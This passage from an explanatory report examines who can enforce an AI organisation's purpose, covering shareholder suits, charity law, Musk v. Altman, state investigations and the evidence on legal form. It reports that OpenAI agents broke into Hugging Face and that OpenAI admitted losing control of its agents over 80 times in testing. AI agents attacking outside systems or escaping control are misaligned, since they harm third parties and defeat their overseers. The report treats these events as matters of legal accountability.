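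| Delaware purpose trust | The enforcer named in the deed or appointed by a court | The trustees departed from the purpose | A court order, removal of trustees |

### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

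| Value of the company | Stake needed if unlisted | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million |
| $1.4 trillion | $28 billion | $2 million |

The last row is roughly Anthropic's position at its offering price of $83 a share. Before the listing, only its largest investors could have met the threshold to sue. Now 24,097 shares are enough at that price, so a hundred people with about $20,000 of stock each could sue together. OpenAI Group is still unlisted, so its shareholders would need $10 billion of stock at the $500 billion value implied by its restructuring.

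Even shareholders who meet the threshold would find it hard to win, because section 365 protects almost any informed, disinterested decision. A board that read the testers' report and discussed it before releasing a model would probably be safe. A charter can also protect directors from paying damages for a failure to balance the interests, unless they had a conflict. The shareholders might then win only an order to reconsider the decision, and the directors could make the same decision again and document it better.

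Shareholders also have little financial reason to bring such a case. If a safety campaigner buys $2 million of stock and wins a two-month testing delay, the campaigner pays the lawyers and the stock may fall. An investor who thinks the board is spending too much on safety can sue under the same section, and would gain from winning.

Shareholders who lost money because a company misdescribed its safety work can sue under securities law without meeting the threshold. Such a suit compensates investors, but the threat of one may make a company more careful about what it promises.

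### Members of guarantee companies and associations

Any member of a UK guarantee company can bring a derivative claim under Part 11 of the Companies Act 2006, with no minimum stake required. In a derivative claim, a member sues a director on the company's behalf because the board will not. The claim can cover negligence, breach of duty or breach of trust.

A member who sues on the company's behalf needs the court's permission to continue the claim. The court must refuse permission if a director trying to achieve the company's purpose would not pursue the claim, or if the members have validly approved what the director did. In the earlier example of a dataset sold to a director for £8 million less than it was worth, a successful claim could recover the £8 million for the company. The member would receive none of it and, if the claim failed, might have to pay the other side's costs, although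 the court can order the company to cover them.

A claim that the directors made the tests too easy would be much weaker, because the law protects directors' honest judgement about how to achieve a purpose. Members have a stronger case if the articles clearly prohibit what the directors plan to do. For example, if the articles forbid exclusive contracts with AI developers, any member can ask a court to stop the board from signing one. Once the company has signed, it is usually too late, because a member cannot use this right to stop the company from carrying out an existing legal obligation.

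For most disagreements, dismissing the board, as Nominet's members did, is cheaper than going to court. A court can occasionally tell a member of a charitable guarantee company how to vote, as it did in *Lehtimäki v Cooper*.

Swiss associations have a simpler procedure. Article 75 of the Civil Code lets any member who did not agree to a resolution challenge it in court within a month of learning about it. The member must show that the resolution breaks the law or the association's statutes. For example, if the statutes require the association to publish its AI tests but 21 of the 40 members at a meeting vote to sell them to one developer, a single opponent can ask a court to cancel the resolution.

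The court will normally only cancel the resolution, not replace it. The majority can then try to change the statutes and vote again. Outsiders cannot use Article 75. ISO's members are national standards bodies, so a consumer group harmed by a weak AI standard would have to persuade one of them to act.

### Charities, foundations and the limits on donors

In the United States, state attorneys general are the main enforcers of a charity's purpose. They can ask a court to remove directors, make them repay money, or move assets to another charity. In California, a charity's own directors and officers can also sue over a breach of its charitable trust. Under *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a director who has sued can continue the case after losing the board seat, so a self-perpetuating board cannot end it by declining to re-elect that director.

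Donors have traditionally had no standing to sue over a gift once they have made it. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled that a foundation that had paid for scholarships at the University of Bridgeport could not sue after the university closed its nursing programme, because the foundation had not reserved a right to enforce the gift. California's courts have been more willing to let donors sue. In 2005 an appeal court there allowed a donor to sue over a $1 million gift for a university professorship because the donor had attached conditions to it.

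Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose unless they have a special interest in the charity, such as living in the housing it provides. If an AI charity exists to benefit all of humanity, almost nobody can show an interest that differs from everyone else's. Outsiders can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, but the attorney general may refuse, and keeps control of any case that goes ahead.

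In England, the Charity Commission can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's property, appoint a temporary manager and remove trustees. It normally has to find misconduct or mismanagement before it removes anyone, and it may not run the charity itself. Someone with a materially greater interest in the charity than the general public can go to court, but first needs permission from the Commission or a judge.

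In January 2024, Swiss law widened access to the authority that supervises foundations. Founders, people who added to the endowment, beneficiaries, creditors, and current and former board members now have a statutory right to complain to it if they have an interest in the foundation's proper administration. A customer who merely relied on a foundation's AI safety tests might still not qualify.

### Musk v. Altman

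Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a donor can get in enforcing an organisation's purpose, and what can stop them. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had taken his money for an open, nonprofit laboratory and then built a business for private gain.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. According to the Grunin Center, she later dismissed Musk's claim for breach of contract but let his claims for fraud and unjust enrichment go forward. These claims helped him past the usual barrier to lawsuits by donors, because a person who says he was tricked out of money is complaining of a wrong to himself. Musk also argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it.

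He had once sought a payment of around $100 billion. On April 7, 2026, shortly before the trial, he asked instead for five court orders:

- an injunction making OpenAI honour its founding commitments
- the removal of Sam Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Greg Brockman as officers of the business
- the transfer to the charity of the equity and other personal benefits that the two men had received
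- the surrender of all gains from what Musk called the unauthorised for-profit conversion
- the reversal of the restructuring

Musk changed his case by promising to keep none of the money. This made it look more like a case an attorney general would bring, since money recovered for a charity's losses belongs to the charity. But he also owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI questioned his motives. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that, the day before the filing, OpenAI asked the two states' attorneys general to investigate what it called Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Limits on donors' standing exist partly to keep such private disputes out of charity law.

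In May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk would first have to overturn the finding on timing to revive the case on appeal.

Deadlines are particularly difficult for donors because a charity can change direction gradually. California generally gives fraud victims three years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the facts. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued. Donors may have no loss to show at the first worrying step, but may miss the deadline if they wait for proof. The attorney general has ten years to bring a case over charitable assets.

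The lawsuit still produced evidence that other enforcers can use. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from the case showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the contract. The personal stakes do not make the contract improper, since its terms may be fair and directors without a conflict may have approved it.

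### California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, but over a different matter: the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards.

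Bonta is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a community. The case does not rest on charity law or the directors' duties, so he does not have to show that OpenAI departed from its mission or that the state owns shares. He could have brought the same claims against an ordinary share company that ran the same tests.

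Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An order on how OpenAI tests its models would address the danger more directly than a shareholder's claim about balancing interests. The complaint also seeks civil penalties, which California's unfair competition law caps at $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the maximum penalty for 80 would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who received a misleading statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

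OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. A shared problem is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

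Other investigations also depend on what OpenAI did rather than on its legal form. Alabama's attorney general is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex (2026). The attorney general's subpoena, a legal demand for documents, defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and several of its companies (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency had the power to demand them from Anthropic even though no charity controls that company.

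### Delaware's investigation

Delaware is more closely connected to OpenAI's legal form because both the Foundation and the Group are incorporated there. Its Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI a year after agreeing not to oppose the restructuring (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

An investigation does not establish that OpenAI broke the law or its agreement. Delaware's attorney general has powers that Alabama's lacks. The conditions Delaware set in October 2025 include safety oversight and notice of major changes in governance, so evidence about the attack could also help show whether OpenAI has met them. In an extreme case, the attorney general can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter if it abuses its powers. That is probably too drastic to be useful against a company with hundreds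 of millions of users.

### Can public enforcers keep up?

OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that attorneys general can supervise an AI company, although critics argue that their offices are too small and have too many other duties. Two state offices examined the restructuring for about a year, hired financial experts, and won terms that kept the nonprofit in control and gave its safety committee power over releases. No donor or shareholder obtained anything comparable. Delaware's review covered the safety mission and the nonprofit's control as well as the price, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

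The offices had unusual leverage, however, because OpenAI needed the restructuring to secure investors' money, and a legal challenge could have delayed it for years. The offices could therefore win concessions without proving in court that OpenAI had done anything wrong, but they lost that leverage once the deal closed.

Outside groups can ask California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act on OpenAI, but the decision is his, and they have not got everything they wanted. More than fifty organisations asked him to stop OpenAI's conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets in full and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. The assets instead stayed with OpenAI's own nonprofit. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition has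 since written to Bonta asking for an independent valuation before OpenAI lists its shares and a review of whether the OpenAI Foundation's board is independent enough.

Some of the promises are also hard to enforce. OpenAI Group must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the Grunin Center points out that the agreements specify no measures, method or outside benchmark. The company could therefore comply by publishing a flattering report each year.

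Lack of information may now be a bigger obstacle than lack of staff. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued about seven weeks later. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages about selected incidents. If that is accurate, even a well-staffed office would struggle to judge the risk before going to court. A lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order fuller disclosure.

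States can also act together. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

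The capacity argument is much stronger for small organisations. The Grunin Center attributes the scrutiny of OpenAI partly to its size and visibility, and warns of an accountability gap for smaller companies that drift from their missions. If a nonprofit that tests AI models on $2 million a year quietly relaxed its tests to please a customer, a coalition of 42 states would be unlikely to notice. The Charity Commission faces a similar problem in England and Wales, where it oversees about 170,000 registered charities.

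Public enforcers also face political pressure. Voters elect the attorneys general of both California and Delaware, and companies have an interest in who wins. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. Two months later, news emerged that Delaware had subpoenaed OpenAI, so the spending evidently had not shielded the company from investigation.

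## Evidence on whether legal form changes conduct

Public enforcers cannot watch every organisation, so a legal form is most useful if it changes what people do when nobody is about to sue them. Researchers have looked for this effect in nursing homes, hospitals and European industrial companies. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the form from the motives of the founders who chose it, since founders who care about a mission tend to choose a form that protects it.

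A comparison of public benefit corporations (PBCs) with ordinary companies can suggest that legal form changes conduct when it does not, because cautious founders may be more likely to choose the PBC form. Social scientists call this the selection problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI laboratories, twenty have cautious founders and would delay a risky release 60% of the time under any legal form, while the other eighty would delay 20% of the time. If all twenty cautious laboratories and twenty of the others became PBCs, and the remaining sixty became ordinary companies, the PBCs would delay 40% of risky releases and the ordinary companies 20%. A researcher might conclude that the PBC form doubles the rate of delay, when it has no effect.

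Some research designs reduce the bias that arises because organisations choose their own legal form. Matching compares organisations of similar size in the same industry, but it cannot match founders on unrecorded motives. A before-and-after study compares organisations that change form with similar ones that do not, so that lasting differences between the two groups cancel out. It can still mislead if the organisations changed form because they were already in trouble. The best evidence would come from a law that forced some organisations to change form, since the change would not be their choice, but such laws are rare.

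### Nursing homes and hospitals

Hansmann used families choosing a nursing home as one example of buyers who cannot judge quality. If his theory is right, nonprofit homes should give better care. In 2009 Comondore and colleagues pooled 82 studies that compared nonprofit and for-profit homes. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, every statistically significant measure of quality favoured the nonprofits in 40 of the studies, and every such measure favoured the for-profits in only three. The remaining studies had less consistent results.

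In the pooled figures, nonprofit homes had about 11% more staff, or better-qualified staff, and about 9% fewer pressure ulcers (bedsores). They also did slightly better on physical restraints and government inspections, but chance could explain those two results. Comondore and colleagues estimated that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home. That estimate assumes ownership causes the whole difference.

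The data are also old, dating from 1965 to 2003, and come mostly from the United States. PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, noted both points when it publicised the results.

Newer studies in other countries mostly report similar results. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, an Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in inner regional areas. But they were no more likely to visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay. Poor care would probably increase those too, so the residents may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. *Drivers of COVID-19 Outcomes in Long-Term Care Facilities Using Multi-Level Analysis*, a review of COVID-19 deaths in care homes, lists for-profit or private ownership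 and nurse staffing among the factors that studies consistently linked to higher mortality.

*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes scored lower in five of six categories of quality, but they also charged about 10% less. The price difference may therefore explain some of the gap in quality.

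None of these studies followed homes that changed form, but Joynt, Orav and Jha followed hospitals that did, in a 2014 article in the medical journal JAMA. They compared 237 US hospitals before and after they became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not convert. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The researchers found no sign that conversion changed death rates, the quality of care or the share of poor patients.

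*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* compares different hospitals at one time. It reports higher death and readmission rates in for-profit hospitals and links part of the gap to nurse staffing. Selection could explain why the two studies disagree, if for-profit hospitals tend to operate in places where results would be worse under any owner. The hospitals that converted may also have been unusual. Many hospitals convert because they need money, and new capital may have offset any harm from the profit motive.

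A change of owner can matter even when the legal form stays the same. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* used data from 2011 to 2019 to compare American nursing homes that received private equity investment with for-profit homes that never did. After the investment, total wages per resident per day were about 8% lower than if the homes had followed the same trend as the others. Revenue was about 7% lower, and profits did not change significantly. A study that put all these homes in one "for-profit" group would not show this difference.

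### Companies that foundations own

In Denmark, foundations control about a quarter of the 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder usually gave the foundation its shares in the company, and the foundation's board members usually choose their own successors. Directors get a fixed fee, typically own no shares and cannot lose their seats to a hostile bidder. Standard economic theory predicts that such companies will be badly run, because nobody in charge gains from running them well.

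*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the rest. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and, after adjusting for the number of managers, lost managers less often.

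The survival figures overstate the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders often create a foundation late in life, perhaps 30 years after starting the business. A company that fails after ten years does so before its founder would have created one, so it counts as a failure of ordinary ownership. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledged this and also looked at companies that had already survived for 30 years. By the age of 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies no longer existed, compared with 80% of the others.

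That comparison is fairer, but founders may still give foundations their strongest companies. The difference in closures was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared foundation-owned companies only with family-owned ones. A committed long-term owner, whether a foundation or a family, may help a company survive.

Foundation-owned companies also seem to make good profits. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 listed companies from more than 40 countries, 97 of them foundation-owned. The annual return on assets of those 97 was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than that of companies of similar size in the same industry.

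Schröder and Thomsen tried several ways to reduce the selection problem, including looking at the 2008 financial crisis, which hit companies whose owners had been in place for years. Foundation-owned companies held their market value better and seem to have cut fewer jobs, although the result for jobs was statistically weak. However, owners were not assigned to companies at random, so cautious companies might have coped better under any owner. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership can compete, not that it is inherently superior.

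Not every country shows the same advantage. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found that these firms performed somewhat worse financially than matched family firms. In a Danish article, Thomsen cautions that there are few companies to study. He estimates, very roughly, that foundations own about 4,300 independent companies worldwide.

Foundations also funded much of this research. *Corrigendum* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations had supported the project, which the original article had not mentioned. Several foundations, including Carlsberg's, funded the 2025 study. This does not make the results wrong, but it makes independently funded studies more valuable.

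Profit and survival are poor measures of whether a company treats the public well. Schröder and Thomsen studied this more directly in *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), using environmental, social and governance ratings of listed companies from 2003 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies scored higher, kept up their efforts during the financial crisis and committed to larger emissions cuts after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. An earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, reported a weaker result, with foundation-owned companies doing better than family firms and no worse than investor-owned ones.

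According to *Research*, Copenhagen Business School's summary of the study, companies owned by charitable foundations tended to score higher than those owned by family foundations. This suggests that a foundation's purpose matters as well as its form. But founders also choose the purpose, and a founder who leaves a company to charity may already have built one that treats people well.

### How close the two boards should be

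*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018 working paper, published in the Journal of Legal Analysis in 2021) compares foundations with one another, rather than with other owners, using data on 110 Danish companies. Hansmann and Thomsen scored each foundation from 0 to 5 for how far its structure encouraged directors to judge the company from a distance. A foundation gained points for having a largely separate board, a separate office, several companies, outside shareholders in the company or a general charitable purpose.

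Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and those that shared more earned 3.8%. Returns were highest when company directors held some of the foundation's seats, but no more than a quarter. One or two shared directors may keep the foundation informed without leaving it to supervise itself. Companies with no shared directors did worse than average, but there were only about eight of them.

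Hansmann and Thomsen argued that selection was less of a problem here because many of these structures arose by accident, from a founder's family situation or circle of friends. Profits could still have shaped the structure, since a successful company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation. To test this, they scored the 1998 structures of 84 of the foundations. Higher scores in 1998 predicted higher profits from 2003 to 2008, but higher profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later.

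The main weakness is that few foundations changed their structure during the study. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company only with itself over time, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant, but with so few changes, this result neither confirms nor refutes the main one.

They also found that each extra point of distance raised the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year by about 60%, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low. This is a plausible way for distance to help, since directors who do not run the company may find it easier to dismiss the chief executive.

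A 1988 Danish law let savings banks become share companies controlled by foundations, and the rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Only six of the 17 banks that converted survived to 2009. In 2011 parliament dropped the requirement, partly in response to the early findings of this research. The shared directors may have contributed to the failures, but there was no group of similar banks with separate boards for comparison, and the financial crisis also destroyed many banks that had no foundation.

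Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The Danish results support critics who want more separation between the boards, but only indirectly, because the study measured good supervision by profit. The Foundation may sometimes need to reduce the company's profit, for example by delaying a model. Directors who can judge managers from a distance would probably be better at that too, but the study did not test this.

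### Benefit corporations

Researchers need a list of benefit corporations to study how they behave, but most states do not publish one. The Grunin Center could confirm close to 7,000 from public data in 13 jurisdictions, about three quarters of them in Colorado and New York. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI Group are incorporated, is probably one of the main centres for the form, but the Grunin researchers found no comprehensive public list there.

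The available lists of benefit corporations also need checking. Colorado's includes more than 3,000, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. Most benefit corporations are privately held, so outsiders may know little about their finances or decisions. Even a careful study of Colorado's companies might not apply to an AI developer that has raised billions from investors.

### Two answers to the Department of War

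In early 2026 the US Department of War offered two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, contract terms that gave it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk to national security. OpenAI then signed a deal with an additional limit on use.

Anthropic wanted protections against the use of its models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down over them. OpenAI argued that a good future requires AI laboratories and government to work closely together, and that its contract had stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified use of AI, including the one Anthropic had been negotiating. Both companies could therefore present their decision as serving the public.

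The Grunin Center at New York University's law school concluded that the benefit corporation form "did not function as a governance constraint in this case". This fits the wide discretion the law gives directors of public benefit corporations. The Center added that the comparison does not prove that a benefit corporation can do everything an ordinary company can.

Customers reacted faster than any shareholder could have through the courts. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, the number of people deleting ChatGPT from their iPhones rose by 295%, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded AI app. That kind of pressure can affect any company that sells to the public, whatever its legal form.

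Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study companies under nonprofit control, think structure may have mattered in the standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), they argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations but differ in who controls them and why. Anthropic's trust exists to keep the company focused on safe AI and takes no profit from it. OpenAI's Foundation can spend its share of the profits on health and other charitable work, so OpenAI can present a military contract as a way to pay for good causes, which Anthropic cannot do.

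Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after both companies had decided. Someone who had read only the two companies' rules on safety and security might have expected OpenAI, not Anthropic, to refuse. On those issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, while Anthropic's may balance it against profit.

OpenAI signed such a contract and Anthropic refused, so PBC status does not dictate the answer. But two cases are very little evidence of whether the form makes one answer more likely.

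Opposite answers from two PBCs would be unsurprising whether or not the legal form affects conduct. Suppose an ordinary AI company would refuse such terms 20% of the time and PBC status raised that to 60%, a very large effect. Two PBCs deciding independently would still give opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the form had no effect, they would do so 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

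The two companies also differed in their leaders, their finances and the terms they discussed, and any of these could explain the result. A better test would compare many developers that received the same offer, including some ordinary share companies. Until then, the most useful evidence would probably come from inside the two companies. If board minutes showed that directors had wanted the contract but turned it down because of the company's stated purpose, that would suggest the form mattered, even in a single case.

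## Matching the form to the task: four worked choices

The evidence is too thin to show that one legal form makes AI organisations behave better than the others. But founders who know what their organisation is for can rule out most forms by asking seven questions in order:

1. Does it need equity capital? If donors, customers and lenders cannot supply enough money, some part of the structure has to be a share company.
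2. Who must be able to dismiss the board? Shareholders, members or outside electors can have this power. If nobody has it, only a court or a regulator can remove a bad board.
3. Who must never be able to capture it? Founders should name the firms, governments or people they have in mind, and check whether each could gain control through votes, money, staff or contracts.
4. Where will income come from? A customer that provides half the budget may have more influence than a member with one vote.
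5. What should happen to the assets if it fails or somebody buys it? An asset lock is much easier to adopt at the start than after members have begun to expect a payout.
6. Who outside it should be able to sue? Charitable status brings in a public enforcer, while most other forms leave enforcement to insiders.
7. In which countries must it act? The answer affects tax relief for donors, where it can employ people and whether governments can join.

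The question of equity comes first because it rules out the most forms. The answers can conflict, for example when a developer needs investors' money but must not let investors choose its board. Its founders can then separate voting rights from investment within one company, add a second entity, or do both.

### A developer that needs tens of billions

Suppose a developer raises $90 billion in three rounds, each time selling new shares that make up 30% of the enlarged company. Founders who began with all the shares would end with about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With one vote per share, they would lose their majority in the second round, when their stake fell to 49%.

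A developer that needs this much money has to be a share company. The best choice is probably a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which a purpose trust with no claim on the profits elects most of the directors, as at Anthropic.

The runner-up is a PBC controlled by a charity, like OpenAI Group. It does better on the sixth question because an attorney general can sue to protect a charity's purpose. But a new charity that got most of its money from one developer would probably be a private foundation, and the tax limit on business holdings could force the charity to give up control. The charity's wealth would also depend on the developer's share price.

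The most important clause would require the trust's consent to any change in its right to elect directors, even if founders, staff and investors all agreed to the change. Investors will want some remedy against bad trustees, so the trust deed should name an outside enforcer, such as a university.

The charter should also require the company to show its directors the safety test results for each major model before release, and it should let the trust's directors halt the release. Finally, the company should give the trust an endowment at the start. An endowment of $50 million earning 4% would provide $2 million a year for independent experts.

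The most likely failure is that the directors have the power to stop a release but never use it, because they fear that researchers would leave for a rival, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

### An evaluator that must not depend on the firms it tests

An evaluator spends most of its money on salaries and computing, so it can usually do without equity. A good choice is a guarantee company with charitable status, whose members are universities, consumer groups and professional bodies with no ties to developers. These members could dismiss a board that was too lenient with a customer. The second-best choice is a public benefit corporation with board seats reserved for people who put the mission first.

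Apollo Research (2026), which tests whether AI models covertly pursue goals of their own, chose the public benefit corporation (PBC). It had been a project inside a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal personality and tax status. In January 2026 it announced that demand for its tests was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also planned to sell tools for monitoring AI agents and raised money from investors to build them.

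The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. It reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The company will reserve a second seat when the board grows to six, so mission directors will hold a third of the seats at either size and the other directors can outvote them. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

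Luthien, another AI safety nonprofit, gave more practical reasons for becoming a PBC. It had joined a start-up programme that requires a for-profit structure, found grants too slow, and was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts.

METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has remained a nonprofit. It started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent at the end of 2023. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers, but it does use a large amount of free access to developers' models. METR competes directly with AI companies for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, points out, so refusing their money makes it harder to hire.

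Apollo Research charges the firms it tests. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), they should generally pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from those firms.

Both evaluators still depend on developers. A developer could end its contract with Apollo or cut off METR's access, and *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to grant access as one factor in how much testing METR can do. Apollo also has investors who presumably want its product to grow, and AI developers may be among the product's best customers. The PBC form suits that product, which needs capital before it earns anything. The case for moving the tests into the same company is weaker. Apollo has a separate product team, but one board is responsible for both activities.

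An evaluator's articles should bar developers, their employees and their large investors from membership and the board. They should also cap the share of income that any one developer provides. If an evaluator with a £10 million budget sets the cap at 10%, losing any one developer costs it at most £1 million a year, which a modest reserve can cover. If one developer paid £6 million, the evaluator might not survive losing it.

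Every testing contract also needs a right to publish. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a 2026 pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports and have the right to explain what their findings can and cannot establish.

Sport offers a way to involve an industry without letting it choose the board. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which tests athletes for banned drugs, was set up as an independent Swiss foundation, according to ITA's *Structure*. Sports bodies propose candidates for its board, but an independent panel vets them.

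The most likely failure is that developers stop granting access after a critical report. An evaluator cannot prevent this through its own constitution. It would need long-term contracts, or a law that obliges developers to submit their models.

### A standards consortium of competing firms

Firms in a standards consortium don't need equity to work together, but each will want a vote, so an association suits them well. A Swiss association is quick to set up and can admit firms from any country. If the consortium wants to sell certificates to firms that meet its standards, it should set up a share company for that business.

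The second-best option is a fund inside an existing organisation, like the Agentic AI Foundation at the Linux Foundation. This is quicker to start, because the host already has staff and a bank account, but it can be hard to leave. *What we learned spinning out a project from Hive to Sentient* describes a small charity that considered hosting another project permanently. Experienced advisers warned it that such arrangements take a lot of work to run, leave doubts about ownership and accountability, and become harder to end the longer they last.

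The voting rules largely determine which standards pass. Suppose a standards committee follows the American National Standards Institute's balance test and has 30 votes, with ten for AI developers, ten for firms that use their models, and ten for researchers and public-interest groups. If a standard needs 20 votes, developers need ten votes from the other groups to pass a weak standard but only one to block a strong one.

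The consortium could also copy a rule from Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) describes a 2011 meeting at which vaccine makers had to leave the room before the board discussed which new vaccines to fund. They objected that they had useful knowledge, such as how long production takes. In later years they could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. If an AI consortium used the later rule when setting the pass mark for a safety test, developers could explain what is technically possible and the other 20 voters would decide.

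The statutes should also require members to license, on fair terms, any patent that a standard depends on. Otherwise one firm could charge its rivals for complying.

The most likely failure is a standard so lenient that every member already meets it, because developers can resign if they lose a vote on a strict one. They have much more reason to stay if large customers or regulators require the standard.

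### An oversight body with members from several states

For governments that want to oversee AI together, a Swiss foundation with international status is probably the better first choice, with a treaty organisation as the runner-up. A treaty can oblige governments to admit inspectors or to ban a dangerous practice, which a private body cannot do. But it can take years to negotiate and may never take effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

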